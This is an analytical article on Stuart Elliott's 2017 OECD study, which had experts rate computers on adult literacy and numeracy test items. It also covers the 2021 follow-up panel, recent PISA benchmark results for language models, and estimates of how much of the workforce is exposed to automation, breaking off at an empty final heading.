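# Stuart Elliott's 2017 OECD report "Computers and the Future of Skill Demand" and the project that grew from it

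## The test and the experts: how the study compared computers with adults

*Computers and the Future of Skill Demand*, by Stuart Elliott, is an exploratory study of how well computers could perform three skills that adults use at work: literacy, numeracy and problem solving with computers. Elliott carried it out at the Centre for Educational Research and Innovation of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which published the report on 27 October 2017. In 2016 Elliott gave 11 computer scientists the questions from an international test for adults and asked them whether computers could answer each one. The OECD had already given the same test to adults in dozens of countries, so Elliott could compare the experts' judgements with workers' scores. In the report, "computers" includes robots and other information technology.

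The OECD's profile *Stuart Elliott* describes him as an economist with a doctorate from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who later trained in cognitive psychology at Carnegie Mellon University and has led studies of educational tests and indicators at the US National Academies. The study's design reflects this background. In the magazine *Issues in Science and Technology*, Elliott (2018) complained that public discussion of AI and jobs dwelt on surprising examples of what machines could do, without comparing them with the full range of tasks people do at work.

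Economists had tried to be more systematic. In the most widely cited attempt, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne started from experts' judgements about 70 occupations, extended them statistically to more than 600 others, and estimated that 47% of US employment was at high risk of automation. Two OECD-supported studies that analysed individual jobs instead of whole occupations arrived at 9% and 14%. *Setting the stage*, the opening chapter of a 2023 OECD follow-up to Elliott's study, describes all three. Estimates that far apart are of little use for planning a school system. Elliott started instead with individual test questions whose difficulty for people the OECD had already measured.

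### The Survey of Adult Skills

The questions came from the Survey of Adult Skills, a survey of people aged 16 to 65 that the OECD runs under its Programme for the International Assessment of Adult Competencies (PIAAC). The first cycle, from 2011 to 2018, covered about 250,000 people in 39 countries and economies, according to *Methodology for assessing AI capabilities using the Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC)*, the chapter on method in the OECD's 2023 report. Most respondents take the test at home with a trained interviewer. The session lasts one to two hours and includes background questions, some of them about how much people read, calculate and use computers at work. Elliott needed those answers to draw conclusions about the workforce from the test scores.

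Literacy items use everyday texts such as job postings, web pages, newspaper articles and emails. Numeracy items deal with budgets, measurements, or statistics in a chart or a news report. The third skill is formally called "problem solving in technology-rich environments", which Elliott shortens to problem solving with computers. In these items, respondents use digital tools to find and evaluate information, communicate, and complete practical tasks. *External Correlates of Adult Digital Problem-Solving Behavior* (2021), a study of records from these items, describes respondents clicking through linked web pages and, where an item involves several environments, switching between panes with labels such as "Web" and "Email". People who are unfamiliar with computers can take literacy and numeracy on paper, but problem solving is tested only on screen, as the US National Center for Education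 Statistics explains in *What does the cognitive assessment of PIAAC measure?* Those people therefore get no problem-solving score.

Elliott claims only that the test items resemble tasks found in many occupations. None of them is an actual task from a particular occupation.

The OECD places people and test items on the same 500-point scale for each skill. It calculates an item's difficulty from the proportion of respondents who solve it, and a person's score from how many items they solve and how hard those items are. By convention, a person has a 67% chance of solving an item whose difficulty equals their score. Someone who scores 300 should therefore solve about two-thirds of the items of difficulty 300, a larger share of easier items and a smaller share of harder ones.

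The OECD makes scores easier to interpret by dividing the literacy and numeracy scales into six proficiency levels, from below Level 1 to Level 5. (The problem-solving scale stops at Level 3, according to Information Access Group's *Computer skills*.) A person in the middle of Level 2 would score close to 67% on a test made up only of Level 2 questions. Elliott reports that adults at Level 3 answer over 90% of Level 2 literacy questions correctly, but less than 30% of Level 4 questions. A Level 3 reader still gets about a third of Level 3 questions wrong, and a computer that performs like a Level 3 adult can also fail many of them.

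Two published literacy items illustrate the scale. The Level 3 item shows a web page about making international telephone calls and requires the respondent to work out when to use a particular calling code. The Level 4 item shows the results of a library-style search for books on genetically modified food, each with a short description, and requires the respondent to pick out the book which claims that the arguments on both sides of the controversy have problems. The calling code in the telephone question also appears on the web page, so a reader or a program can nearly answer the question by searching for it. No word in the book question leads to the right book, so the respondent has to understand each description and notice which one criticizes both sides. Only 12% of US adults score at Level 4 or above and can reliably answer questions like that.

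Items get harder in fairly regular ways. At the bottom of the literacy scale, the reader has to find one plainly stated fact in a short text. By Levels 2 and 3, the texts are long or dense and finding the answer may take several steps. At Levels 4 and 5, the reader has to draw complex inferences from texts in which wrong information is as prominent as correct information. Numeracy items range from one-step operations such as counting, through two or more steps with decimals, fractions or percentages, to problems that combine different kinds of mathematics and are set in abstract or long material. These features make items hard for people, and Elliott wanted the experts to judge whether they also make items hard for computers.

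### The experts and their instructions

Social scientists who study the economic effects of AI recommended some members of Elliott's panel, and other computer scientists recommended the rest. According to the OECD, Elliott wanted the panel to cover natural language processing (the handling of human language by computers), reasoning, commonsense knowledge, computer vision, machine learning and integrated systems. Several dozen people outside the OECD, including the economist David Autor and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, commented on the plan or helped to find experts.

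The OECD's *Changes in AI capabilities in literacy and numeracy between 2016 and 2021*, another chapter of the 2023 report, lists the 11 experts who rated the items: Jill Burstein, Ernest Davis, Ken Forbus, Art Graesser, Jerry Hobbs, Rebecca Passonneau, Vasile Rus, Vijay Saraswat, Jim Spohrer, Mark Steedman and Moshe Vardi. Davis works on representing commonsense knowledge, Forbus on reasoning by analogy, Hobbs on computational linguistics, and Graesser on how people and machines comprehend text. The group was distinguished but small, so two or three unusually hopeful or gloomy members could shift a result. A panel assembled by recommendation may also share the outlook of the people who recommended its members.

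They met for two days in 2016 at the Russell Sage Foundation, an American funder of social science. The foundation also paid for the meeting with a grant of $26,740. According to its grant notice, *Comparing the Skill Levels of Computers with the Skills Possessed By Adults*, the study had a scholarly purpose but was also meant to help define the minimum skills that adults will need to compete with computers.

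The experts received the test materials in advance. At the meeting they agreed on ground rules, rated each item individually as Yes, Maybe or No, and then discussed their ratings as a group. Three experts (Davis, Forbus and Graesser) also rated what computers would be able to do in 2026. The panel had little time to cover 57 literacy items and 56 numeracy items, by the OECD's later count, as well as the problem-solving section. When someone thought a particular technique could solve an item, the discussion often went no further than naming a relevant research article, and the group could not reach a shared understanding of what each technique could do. The OECD gave this as a reason for allowing more discussion when it repeated the exercise.

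Whether a computer could answer a test question depends on which computer it is and how much help it gets. No existing system had been built for the Survey of Adult Skills, so the experts had to imagine one. The ground rules set two limits on the system they could imagine.

One limit was that the experts were to consider only techniques that researchers had already demonstrated, whether or not anyone sold a product that could do the task. The study was meant to show what may happen to work over the next few decades, so it looked to the research literature, where techniques appear long before most employers use them. Elliott points out that a new production technology often takes a decade or more to spread, and sometimes never does, so the economy of 2017 mostly reflected computer techniques several decades old.

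The other limit was on the effort of adapting those techniques to the test. Elliott describes it as about a year's work by several people, costing no more than $1 million, and compares it to what a large company might spend to automate a set of reading tasks that its workers perform often. The follow-up study set the same limits on time and money. Under its instructions, a team could spend the money on training a system with relevant examples, or on coding in specific vocabulary, relationships and ways of representing things like charts and tables.

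A Yes therefore means that an expert believed a competent team could use known methods to get a computer to answer the item within a year and for a million dollars. Nobody built the system, and Elliott concedes that the analysis relies on judgement where the performance of working machines would be better evidence. The defence is that the panel knew the research literature well enough to gauge the state of the art. That is reasonable for techniques in an expert's own field but weaker for recent results in other fields, and the two-day format left little time for one expert to bring the others up to date.

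### Why use a test made for people?

AI researchers have their own tests, called benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks used to score and compare different systems. Elliott chose a human test instead, and the OECD explains why in the follow-up report.

A test item defines a task more precisely than a phrase like "reading" or "clerical work", which two experts may interpret differently. Experts rating the telephone question all see the same web page and the same required answer. The OECD expects this precision to make experts' ratings more consistent with each other. It did so only in part, because the items don't specify what sort of machine is supposed to perform the task, and the experts disagreed about how general that machine had to be.

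The comparison with people matters more to Elliott's argument. He thinks an economy built on work needs most people to have some skill in which they do better than computers, so it is not enough to know that some people read better. Computers that read at Level 1 would threaten few workers, because few adults read that badly, but computers that read at Level 3 would threaten a great many. Telling these situations apart requires knowing how the skill is distributed among adults, which the Survey of Adult Skills shows by country, age and occupation.

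A standardised test also stays the same, so a later panel can rate the same items and show whether anything has changed. Teachers and education researchers already know roughly what such a test measures, which isn't true of most AI benchmarks.

The OECD acknowledges two objections to this. One is overfitting, the danger that a system does well on a test and then fails at tasks only slightly different from it. Tests work for people because human abilities tend to be correlated, so somebody who can handle the survey's texts can probably handle a tenancy agreement that isn't in it. The same can't be assumed of a machine tuned to the survey's texts. The OECD replies that overfitting threatens any instrument for evaluating AI, whether or not it is a human test. That is true, but it doesn't reduce the danger here, and the ground rules arguably increased it by allowing a team a year to fit its system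 to this very test. The follow-up study tightened the rules somewhat by telling experts to imagine one system for all the literacy items and another for all the numeracy items, which at least ruled out a separate system for every question.

The experts raised the second objection. Tests written for people leave out abilities that nearly everyone has, such as seeing what is in a picture or applying common sense, because such questions would not distinguish one adult from another. Machines may lack those abilities. One numeracy item requires the respondent to count packaged bottles in an image. Most adults find it easy, and the arithmetic is trivial for a computer, yet the experts gave computers their lowest rating on it because the packaging hides much of the bottles and a vision system would fail to recognise them. The OECD concedes that the item, taken by itself, is a misleading measure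 of numeracy.

As a remedy, some experts proposed listing the separate abilities that each item requires and rating computers on each one. The OECD decided against this because the experts would first have had to agree on the list. In the follow-up study, it instead asked experts who doubted that AI could do a whole item which parts AI could do, and asked all the experts to explain their ratings. The wider project would also borrow tests from research on animals and young children, which do measure the abilities that healthy adults share.

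The bottle problem undermines conclusions about computers' numeracy, but it matters less for conclusions about work, because a stock clerk who has to count bottles also has to see them, and an employer gains little from a machine that could do the sum only if someone else did the looking. Overfitting would make computers look more capable than they are, while hidden demands on vision or common sense would make them look worse at the tested skill than they are. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out.

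In *Project goals, constraints and next steps*, Elliott reports that AI experts later raised a broader complaint. They were repeatedly concerned that human tests measure the differences that matter for decisions about people, which may not be the differences that matter for AI. In response, Elliott came to favour combining expert judgement with direct tests of AI systems. But most of those direct tests have no human results for comparison, and the human results that do exist often come from small samples or from specialists.

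## What the experts concluded, and what happened when the exercise was repeated

According to the OECD's later summary, Elliott's experts in 2016 rated computers as roughly equal to Level 2 adults in all three skills. Half of US adults read at or below that level. The panel produced a grid of answers from 11 experts on more than a hundred items, which then had to be reduced to a number. The OECD has used two rules for this, and they can give very different results.

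### Two ways to score the same ratings

Elliott used the average rule in the pilot study, which takes the mean of the experts' ratings on each item and then the mean across items. For the follow-up study, the OECD switched to the majority rule, which counts an item as solvable if most of the experts who gave a definite answer said Yes. The score is the share of items counted as solvable.

Suppose ten experts rate two items. On the first, six say computers can do it and four say they can't. On the second, two say they can and eight say they can't. The average rule scores the items at 60% and 20%, which makes 40% overall. The majority rule counts only the first item as one computers can do, which makes 50% overall.

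The gap can be much wider than ten points. If 11 experts split 6 to 5 in favour on every item of a test, the average rule gives 55% and the majority rule gives 100%. If one of the six then changes their answer on every item, the average falls to 45% and the majority score falls to zero. But the average is harder to interpret, because a score of 50% might mean that computers can do half the items or that the experts can't agree about any of them. The OECD prefers the majority rule for this reason, and accepts that it discards minority opinions.

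### The 2016 ratings

In his *Issues in Science and Technology* article, *Artificial Intelligence, Robots, and Work*, Elliott describes several checks of the Level 2 result for literacy. He left out items when an expert was unsure about them, kept only the items with high agreement, and dropped the experts with the most extreme views. Computers came out at Level 2 each time. To get an upper bound, he also counted an item as solvable if just three of the 11 experts thought it was, since a few might have known of a new technique that the rest had missed. This put computers close to Level 3, as did three panel members' forecasts for ten years ahead.

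The majority rule gives slightly higher results for the same literacy ratings. By that rule, computers in 2016 could answer 55% of the items, including all of those at Level 1 and below, 71% at Level 2, 48% at Level 3 and 20% at Level 4 and above. A Level 2 adult would get 41% of the whole literacy test right and a Level 3 adult 67%, according to the OECD's *Implications of evolving AI capabilities for employment and education*, the closing chapter of its 2023 report. The computers' 55% is about halfway between the two.

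The choice of rule matters much more in numeracy. The OECD's later figures imply that, by the majority rule, computers in 2016 could answer about 80% of the numeracy items, including 82% at Level 3 and 75% at Level 4 and above. A Level 3 adult would get 74% of the test right. The majority rule therefore puts computers above Level 3, while the OECD's summary of the pilot study put them at Level 2 using the same ratings, which is a reason to be wary of quoting a single level for numeracy.

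The OECD rescored only literacy and numeracy, and the follow-up study left out problem solving with computers, so the comparison does not cover that skill after 2016.

The experts' individual ratings varied widely, even though they had all read the same items under the same ground rules. If only definite answers are counted, Ernest Davis thought computers could do 19% of the numeracy items, Art Graesser 21%, Ken Forbus 51%, Vasile Rus 70%, Jim Spohrer 91% and Jerry Hobbs 98%. On about 40% of the literacy items and half of the numeracy items, at least three of the 11 experts answered Maybe or Don't know. On a typical item in either skill, about three-quarters of the experts who gave a definite answer agreed with each other.

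### The follow-up study

In 2021 the OECD asked another panel of 11 experts to assess whether AI could answer the literacy and numeracy items. Six of them had taken part in the pilot study: Davis, Forbus, Graesser, Hobbs, Rus and Spohrer. The experts rated the items in an online survey and then discussed them in a four-hour workshop. They used a five-point scale, from 0% (confident that AI could not answer the item) to 100% (confident that it could). To compare the results with those from 2016, the OECD treated 0% and 25% as No, 50% as Maybe, and 75% and 100% as Yes.

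The panel disagreed so much about numeracy that the OECD brought in four specialists in AI mathematical reasoning, who rated the numeracy questions in 2022. They received more information about the test and had to describe a single system that could handle all of it. Their ratings were still close to those of the original 11 experts. The OECD published the results in *Is Education Losing the Race with Technology?* (2023).

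The table shows the share of items that AI could answer, according to the majority rule, first for everyone who took part in each study and then for the six experts who took part in both. The last figure in the right-hand column is an estimate that weights the six experts' results by the number of items at each level.

| Items | Literacy, full panels | Literacy, same six experts | Numeracy, full panels | Numeracy, same six experts |
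|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 3 | 48% → 68% | 33% → 76% | 82% → 63% | 54% → 93% |
| Level 4 and above | 20% → 70% | 22% → 78% | 75% → 40% | 20% → 60% |
| Whole test | 55% → 80% | 48% → 85% | 80% → 66% | about 60% → about 85% |

The experts' rating of computers' literacy rose by 25 points. The OECD attributes this to language models that developers first train on large amounts of text and then adapt to particular tasks, an approach that became popular in 2018. The experts often had one such model, OpenAI's GPT-3, in mind when rating the items. ChatGPT came out about a year after the main survey.

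The statistical evidence for the literacy rise is weaker than the OECD suggests. The OECD calls the increase in the experts' average ratings significant at p = 0.08, although the usual threshold is 0.05. That figure comes from a one-sided test, which checks only for a rise. In an ordinary two-sided test, the OECD's t-value of 1.5 with 20 degrees of freedom gives a p-value of about 0.15. The OECD's test also assumes that the two groups of experts are independent, but six people were in both.

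Comparing those six experts' earlier and later ratings is a better method, since a change of panel can't explain the difference. Five of the six raised their literacy ratings, and the joint score for all six under the majority rule rose from 48% to 85%. The p-value for the change in their average ratings is 0.05, again one-sided, but a test on six people can't settle much. The more persuasive evidence is that the rise was large, appeared under both scoring rules, and came just when language models were improving quickly on the AI field's own benchmarks.

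Rus was the exception. He told the workshop that in 2021 he had imagined a more general system that could handle literacy tasks as flexibly as a person, and had rated it more strictly. He said he hadn't become more pessimistic about the technology.

### Why did rated numeracy fall?

Computers presumably did not get worse at using numbers between 2016 and 2021, and the OECD called the 14-point fall implausible. It suggested several explanations: the panel had changed, some experts had a more general system in mind, and in 2016 there had been too little research for anyone to judge well.

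The change of panel explains much of the difference between the two sets of numeracy ratings. As a group, the six experts who took part in both studies rated computers' numeracy higher the second time, at every level of difficulty. The full 2016 panel credited computers with 82% of Level 3 items, but the figure falls to 54% without the five experts who left after the pilot study, so those five must have been considerably more optimistic than the six who stayed. Their replacements were more pessimistic. The OECD's *Experts' assessments of AI capabilities in literacy and numeracy* describes two opposed camps among the 15 people who rated numeracy in the follow-up study: five whose average ratings were between 0% and 20%, and four whose averages were between 80% and 100%. The optimists included Forbus, Hobbs and Spohrer, who had all taken part in the pilot, while Rus was the only pilot participant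 among the pessimists.

The majority rule then magnified the effect. The experts were so divided that the winning side on a typical numeracy item had only 62% of the definite votes. There was a two-thirds majority on 18 of the 56 numeracy items, compared with 48 of the 57 literacy items. At the harder levels, one vote usually decided the result. The 40% at Level 4 and above represents two of the five items that had any majority. Under the average rule, numeracy still fell, but by less at Level 3 and above, where the majority rule had shown the steepest drops.

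The experts were also confused about what sort of system to imagine, and the workshop discussions show how this led to reasonable but conflicting ratings. One numeracy item shows a salesperson's mileage log and asks for the travel expenses due for her last trip. The respondent multiplies the miles by a rate and adds a fixed daily amount. Some experts argued that a question-answering system could learn to do this from enough similar tables, and rated the item high. Others were considering a single system for all the numeracy items, including those with maps, graphs and photographs. They accepted that this one item might be solvable but doubted that anyone could build such a system, so they rated the item low.

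The experts were asked to imagine one system for the whole numeracy test, but they could still disagree about what counts as one system. An optimist proposed training a separate program for each type of question and adding a classifier to send each item to the right program. This would technically be a single system, but the experts thought it would be useless outside the test and would break if the questions changed slightly. Some of the pessimists imagined a model trained on text, images and numbers together, which they considered still in development.

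The experts had a milder version of the same dispute about literacy. Some thought that "shallow" processing, such as finding the passage whose wording best matches the question, would be enough for certain items, while others thought the whole test required a system that understood the texts. The optimists said that raising the budget from $1 million to more than $10 million would produce a system that could master the literacy test. The pessimists replied that a general system needed a breakthrough, which more money would not guarantee.

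Rus's ratings show how much one person's reading of the instructions could affect the results. His average numeracy rating fell from 70% to 2%, and he gave the same reason as for literacy. The averages rose for Forbus (51% to 98%), Graesser (21% to 59%), Davis (19% to 48%) and Spohrer (91% to 98%), and fell slightly for Hobbs (98% to 95%). The mean for all six rose from 58% to 67%, which was not a statistically significant change in the OECD's test (p = 0.65). Without Rus, it rose from 56% to 80%.

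The OECD's remaining explanation, that the 2016 panel overestimated computers for lack of evidence, has less support. The experts were less certain in 2016, when half the numeracy items drew at least three uncertain answers, against 18% in the follow-up study. But if overestimation were the main cause, the returning experts should have lowered their ratings of computers once they knew more, and most of them raised their ratings. The explanation may fit the five experts who left, but nobody asked them to rate the items again.

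The OECD concluded from the discussions that AI's numeracy had probably not changed much between 2016 and 2021. Researchers had paid little attention to problems in which a machine must first work out, from words or a picture, which calculation to do. The OECD's conclusion may be right, but the ratings can't confirm it because they indicate a fall, a small rise or a large rise, depending on whose answers one counts.

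### The forecasts for 2026

Both panels also made predictions for 2026, which can now be checked. By the majority rule, the pilot study's three forecasters, Davis, Forbus and Graesser, expected computers to answer 91% of literacy items at Level 3 and 80% at Level 4 and above. In numeracy, they expected 86% at Level 3 and 40% at Level 4 and above. These three had been the panel's most sceptical members about numeracy, and their 40% forecast for the hardest items in 2026 was lower than the full panel's rating of computers' performance on those items in 2016.

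The 2021 panel expected AI to reach 100% in both skills by 2026. The four mathematics specialists, who gave a single forecast for the whole numeracy test, also expected 100%. Under the majority rule, the panel's 100% means that on every item most of the experts with a definite opinion expected AI to succeed, though individual experts could still doubt particular items.

The closest recent evidence comes from the OECD's test for 15-year-olds, the Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA). The OECD tried GPT models on PISA questions in 2023, but models have improved a lot since. *mmPISA-bench* (Sapenov and Savelka, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on 25 published PISA questions, 14 in reading and 11 in mathematics. Each model answered every question five times in each of 43 languages. When set to reason at length before answering, GPT-5.1 got 96.8% right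 in English and Claude Opus 4.5 got 100%. Across all the languages, they got 95.7% and 96.6% respectively.

So leading models now answer written reading and mathematics questions of this kind almost without error. The 2021 panel's forecast was roughly accurate, at least for text, but the pilot experts' forecast for hard numeracy items looks much too low. Both models Sapenov and Savelka tested date from November 2025, so the results probably understate what the best models can do at the end of 2026.

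The models also did this without the year and $1 million of adaptation that the ground rules allowed, and Sapenov and Savelka only told them what format to answer in. Running the official translations of the questions in every language and at every setting cost about $198 for the Claude models and $82 for GPT-5.1, or less than a cent per answer. A single model handled both reading and mathematics, which is much closer to the general system that the pessimists of 2021 had in mind than to a set of programs built for one test.

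There are still reasons not to treat the PISA results as a score on the Survey of Adult Skills. There were only 25 questions, and some may have been in the models' training data because the OECD had already published them. All were multiple-choice, whereas the adult test also requires people to type answers or highlight passages. GPT-5.1 also did worse on harder questions. Averaged over all settings, including those with little or no reasoning, it got 99% of the easiest questions right but only 76% of those at PISA's two highest levels.

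The most important difference is that Sapenov and Savelka left out every question that needed a picture. Numeracy items in the adult survey are full of charts, maps and images, which the experts had argued about most. In *PISA-Bench*, Haller, Barth and colleagues (2025) tested models on 122 older PISA questions that can only be answered by looking at an image. The best model, GPT-4o, scored 71% in English, and models did worst on spatial and geometric problems. GPT-4o is a 2024 model, so its score is a poor guide to what current models can do with images. The 2021 panel's forecast for numeracy items that depend on images, such as the one with the half-hidden bottles, needs to be tested on newer models.

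## From test ratings to shares of the workforce

In the study's headline figures, Elliott reported that 62% of workers in OECD countries use the three skills every day at a proficiency level that computers are close to reproducing. Another 13% use them every day at a higher level, and the remaining 25% don't use them daily.

To get these figures, Elliott took each worker's proficiency from the Survey of Adult Skills, and how often they used the skills at work from its background questions. He put workers who didn't use the skills daily in one group. He divided the rest by whether their proficiency was above the level that, according to the experts' ratings, computers were close to reproducing. About five in six of the daily users were at or below that level.

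The 25% are not necessarily safe from automation. They rely on skills the study didn't examine, so it doesn't show how well computers could do their work.

In the foreword, Andreas Schleicher, the OECD's director for education and skills, rounded the 62% up to two-thirds and described these workers' proficiency as "on a par with that of computers". Elliott had written only that computers were close to reproducing it. The difference matters because the figure would be considerably smaller if it counted only workers whose proficiency computers could already reproduce.

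### Where Elliott drew the line

The experts' average ratings put computers at Level 2, but Elliott's 13% doesn't match a cutoff at that level. According to the OECD's 2023 report, 70% of workers use literacy daily, and 32% use it daily with proficiency at Level 2 or below. That leaves 38% who use it daily with higher proficiency. If Level 3 also counts as within computers' reach, only 11% of workers remain above computers' level, close to Elliott's figure.

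Elliott confirmed this in a blog post on the day the report came out. He wrote that current techniques were close to allowing computers to perform at Level 3 in literacy and numeracy, and that this was at or above the proficiency of 89% of adults in OECD countries.

In *Issues in Science and Technology*, Elliott described Level 3 as the upper bound of what the panel thought computers could do in literacy, and that bound rested partly on forecasts for 2026. An OECD note on the future of skills, which cites the 2017 report, puts about 30% of the workforce at or below computers' current level in literacy and numeracy, and forecasts that computers will match 60% to 70% of workers by 2026. Elliott's 62% falls within the 2026 range. The 30% presumably counts only people who also use the skills daily, since more than half of all adults score at Level 2 or below.

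So the panel's central estimate for 2016 implies a share about half as large as the headline figure. There is still a case for the higher line, because Elliott was interested in how work would change over several decades, and for that purpose computers' near-future abilities matter more than their current ones. The higher line also proved a good guess in literacy, where the follow-up panel put AI at Level 3 or better only five years later.

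### The shares in the follow-up study

In 2023 the OECD repeated the calculation for literacy and numeracy separately. The table shows how much the result depends on where the cutoff is set. The last column shows the daily users who remain after subtracting those at Level 3 or below.

| Skill | Workers who use it daily | Daily users at Level 2 or below | Daily users at Level 3 or below | Daily users at Level 4 or 5 |
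|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literacy | 70% | 32% | 59% | 11% |
| Numeracy | 50% | 27% | 44% | 6% |

For literacy, the OECD used Level 3 as the cutoff and concluded that AI could affect the reading tasks of 59% of the workforce. For numeracy, it gave shares for both the Level 2 and Level 3 cutoffs because, by the experts' ratings, AI did better than Level 2 adults on most questions but came close to Level 3 adults on only some.

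Moving the line by one level changes the literacy share by 27 percentage points because so many workers are at Level 3. Disagreement among experts about whether computers read like a weak or a strong Level 3 adult could therefore raise or lower that share by a quarter of the workforce.

The 62% of 2017 and the 59% of 2023 don't form a trend. The second figure is slightly lower, although the experts' literacy ratings had risen sharply in between. Elliott's figure covers three skills together, while the OECD's covers literacy alone, which fewer people use daily. The panels and the scoring rules also differed. Both studies placed the line at Level 3, the first because computers were approaching it and the second because they had reached it, so the share could not reflect the progress between them. The difference can't reflect a change in the workforce either, because both studies took their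 data on workers from the survey's first cycle.

### Elliott's argument from the numbers

Elliott argues that there is cause for concern because workers with low and middling literacy have been reading more at work, computers will probably reduce the demand for that reading, and education can't raise most people's literacy enough for them to avoid the effect.

For the first step, Elliott compared the Survey of Adult Skills with the International Adult Literacy Survey, which tested adults between 1994 and 1998. He found that workers at every level of proficiency had become more likely to use literacy at work. Over the same period, the proportion of highly proficient workers had fallen in most OECD countries, so people with low or moderate proficiency did most of the extra reading.

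The OECD's *Evolution of human skills versus AI capabilities*, a chapter of the 2023 report, shows that across the 19 countries and economies in both surveys, the share of workers at Levels 4 and 5 fell by three percentage points to 13%, while the share at Level 2 rose by four points. People became more educated, but populations also aged and included more immigrants, and both trends are associated with lower average scores on these tests.

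These changes are small, and the two tests were not identical. More than half of the literacy items in the newer survey had also appeared in the older one, which allowed the OECD to put the results on a common scale. But *Literacy and numeracy proficiency in IALS, ALL and PIAAC* (Paccagnella, 2016) warns that the OECD could not determine how differences in the way countries ran the surveys affected the comparison. It also reports anomalies in the older data for Italy and Poland, and Poland is one of only three countries where workers' literacy appeared to improve. The evidence is good enough to show that high proficiency did not become more common, but a fall of three points is less certain.

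Elliott thought this result contradicted a common view in economics. Many economists measure skill by wages, and conclude from the growth of well-paid jobs that more people now do highly skilled work. Elliott said this appears to be wrong, at least for literacy. A well-paid job may still require more expertise or more skill with people, even if it doesn't require better reading.

The second step is a prediction that demand would fall for workers whose proficiency was no better than computers', because Elliott expected strong economic pressure to use the new techniques over the coming decades. These workers would become less valuable for many tasks, which would reduce employment in some cases and wages in others. The growth in reading by workers with low and middling proficiency would probably reverse.

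By 2023 that reversal had not begun. The OECD's *How has skills use changed over time* (2026) compares the first and second cycles of the Survey of Adult Skills in 27 countries and economies. Workers reported using reading, writing, numeracy and digital skills more often than a decade earlier, and in most areas the increase was greater for workers without an upper secondary qualification. Most of the increase for this group happened within occupations, so their jobs had come to involve more of these skills.

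This is only weak evidence against Elliott, who was writing about change over decades. The second cycle took place too soon after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 to show much of the effect of language models. It also measures how often people use a skill, so a clerk who checks machine-drafted letters still counts as reading every day. But the use of basic skills at work did not fall quickly in the first six years.

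In the third step, Elliott used the survey to estimate how far education could go in teaching people to read and calculate better than computers do. Elliott reported that, on average in OECD countries, 21% of adults with tertiary education are above Level 3 in literacy and 23% in numeracy. The highest national figures for this group are 37% in literacy, in Japan, and 36% in numeracy, in Sweden. So even if every country gave everybody a degree and taught as well as Japan or Sweden, most adults would still be at or below Level 3. Elliott knew of no education policy that had brought even half of a population above that level.

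If anything, this estimate overstates what education could achieve. Some people with degrees would have been strong readers anyway, so sending everybody else to university would probably not produce the same results. Recent trends aren't encouraging either. According to the OECD, 15-year-olds' reading improved significantly between 2000 and 2018 in only three of the 23 OECD countries with complete data. Their mathematics scores have risen since 2003 in five of 29 countries and fallen in 13. The OECD's more recent *How adults' proficiency in key information-processing skills has changed* shows that literacy gaps among adults have widened in most countries because literacy has declined among those with poorly educated parents.

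Education has transformed workforces before. Elliott cites figures for the United Kingdom, where average schooling rose from 4.8 years in 1890 to 13.1 in 1998. But the increase took more than a century, and the results since the 1990s show that more schooling doesn't always produce better readers.

The education argument depends heavily on which level computers have reached. Half of US adults already score at Level 3 or above, so if computers had stayed at Level 2, educating most people past them would have been a realistic aim. If computers are at Level 3, that aim looks hopeless, and if they can do the whole test, it makes no sense. The OECD concluded from its 2021 panel's forecast that if AI masters all the items, even highly proficient adults may be unable to compete with it, and schools may do better to teach students to work with AI systems.

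The OECD also considered training people in the parts of literacy where AI was weakest. In 2021 the experts thought AI could answer 94% of the questions that involved finding information in a text, but only 44% of those that involved evaluating it. An average adult had a 37% chance of answering an evaluation question correctly. Teaching people to judge whether a text is credible has other benefits, but these figures give little reason to expect it to give them a lasting advantage over machines.

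### From a skill to a job

An employer may still need a worker even if computers can match the worker's reading. Elliott wrote that his study covered one set of skills and was not a complete basis for forecasting employment, since some tasks also require common sense, expert reasoning, vision, physical movement or social interaction. He also did not address how quickly employers would adopt the techniques. The OECD later wrote that adoption depends on factors including cost, regulation and social acceptance.

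Workers rarely use literacy alone, according to the OECD's figures. The OECD looked at eight other kinds of skill (writing, digital skills, problem solving, learning at work, influencing people, co-operating, organising and physical work). Some 36% of all workers use literacy daily together with at least five of these, and fewer than 1% use it with none. The OECD regards a varied mix as protection, because a machine is less likely to reproduce many skills at once. It considers the 20% of workers who combine literacy with no more than three of the other skills more exposed. That reasoning seems right for a job that combines reading with lifting and negotiating, but it is less reassuring where the other skills are writing and using a spreadsheet, which computers may also learn to do.

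The threshold for daily use is also low. The follow-up study counted workers as daily users of literacy if they did any one of a list of things every day, from reading books to reading emails. About 52% of workers read memos or emails daily, but only 8% read professional journals and 8% read books. Numeracy is similar. Between 26% and 38% of workers use a calculator, work with fractions or percentages, or calculate costs every day, while 3% use advanced mathematics or statistics. A gardener who reads one email each morning counts as a daily user of literacy, even though a program that reads email could not replace the gardener.

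Another problem is that Elliott divides workers by what they can do, while automation depends on what their jobs require. The OECD's *Which skills are used where* describes a persistent gap between the two, with workers in many countries reading, calculating and solving problems less than their proficiency would suggest. An excellent reader whose job involves only short, simple messages belongs to Elliott's 13%, although a computer at Level 2 could handle those messages. The 13% may therefore overstate the number of secure workers, just as the 62% overstates the number of threatened ones because the bar for daily use is low.

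Daniel Goroff made the sharpest published criticism in a reply to Elliott's 2018 article that appeared in *Issues in Science and Technology*'s *Skills for Future Workers*. Goroff accused Elliott of the "lump of labour" fallacy, the assumption that the amount of work is fixed, so that whatever machines do is lost to people. As a counterexample, he noted that demand for bank tellers rose after banks introduced cash machines. He also pointed out that even if people who can do only what machines can do will have no jobs, it doesn't follow that people who can do more will have them.

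The first charge is only partly fair. Elliott didn't assume a fixed amount of work. In the article that Goroff was answering, he pointed out that farming fell from about 80% of the workforce to a few per cent, and that people found other work. He worried that the new jobs might require skills most people can't acquire. But the tellers do show that automating part of a job can increase the demand for the people who do the rest of it, and Elliott's calculation can't represent this. As for the logical error, Elliott's argument needs only the weaker claim that most people must have better skills than computers to stay in work, not that such skills would be sufficient.

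Other replies were friendlier. The economist Stefan Wolter agreed that mass upskilling was unlikely to work, but thought Elliott was asking the wrong question. He wanted education authorities to ask which goods and services people will prefer to buy from other people, whatever machines can do. Arthur Graesser, a member of Elliott's panel, saw reasons for optimism that people would keep their lead on tasks at Levels 3 to 5. One was that AI didn't apply what it had learned from one specialised task to another. But he also thought computers might take the lead within particular fields, where they had little need to generalise. The rise of general language models has since weakened his case for optimism.

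### Why the job-automation estimates are so different

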